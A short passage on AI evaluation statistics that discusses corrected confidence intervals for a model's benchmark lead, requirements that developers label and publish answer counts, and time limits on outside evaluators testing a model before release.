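A corrected interval printed beside the raw one is the easiest for readers to use. But a developer could meet this requirement alone and still report a lead of 11.7 points (4.6 to 18.7). The requirement is useful only if the developer must also label both models' answers and publish the counts.

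An outside evaluator can work with confidential or dangerous answers and has less reason than the developer to favour a method that makes the model look good. Time is the main constraint. The evaluation group Apollo Research had three days to test Astra before release, and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of them. Labelling 400 answers at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, which a small team could manage in three days. Reading thousands of long coding sessions would require much longer access.

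All of these designs would also make some real gains look unproven. If B were truly 7 points better, an interval extending 8 points either way would usually include zero. The developer would need roughly 600 labels per model for an 80% chance of showing that the gain was real. A developer who didn't want to do the extra labelling could make a weaker claim instead.
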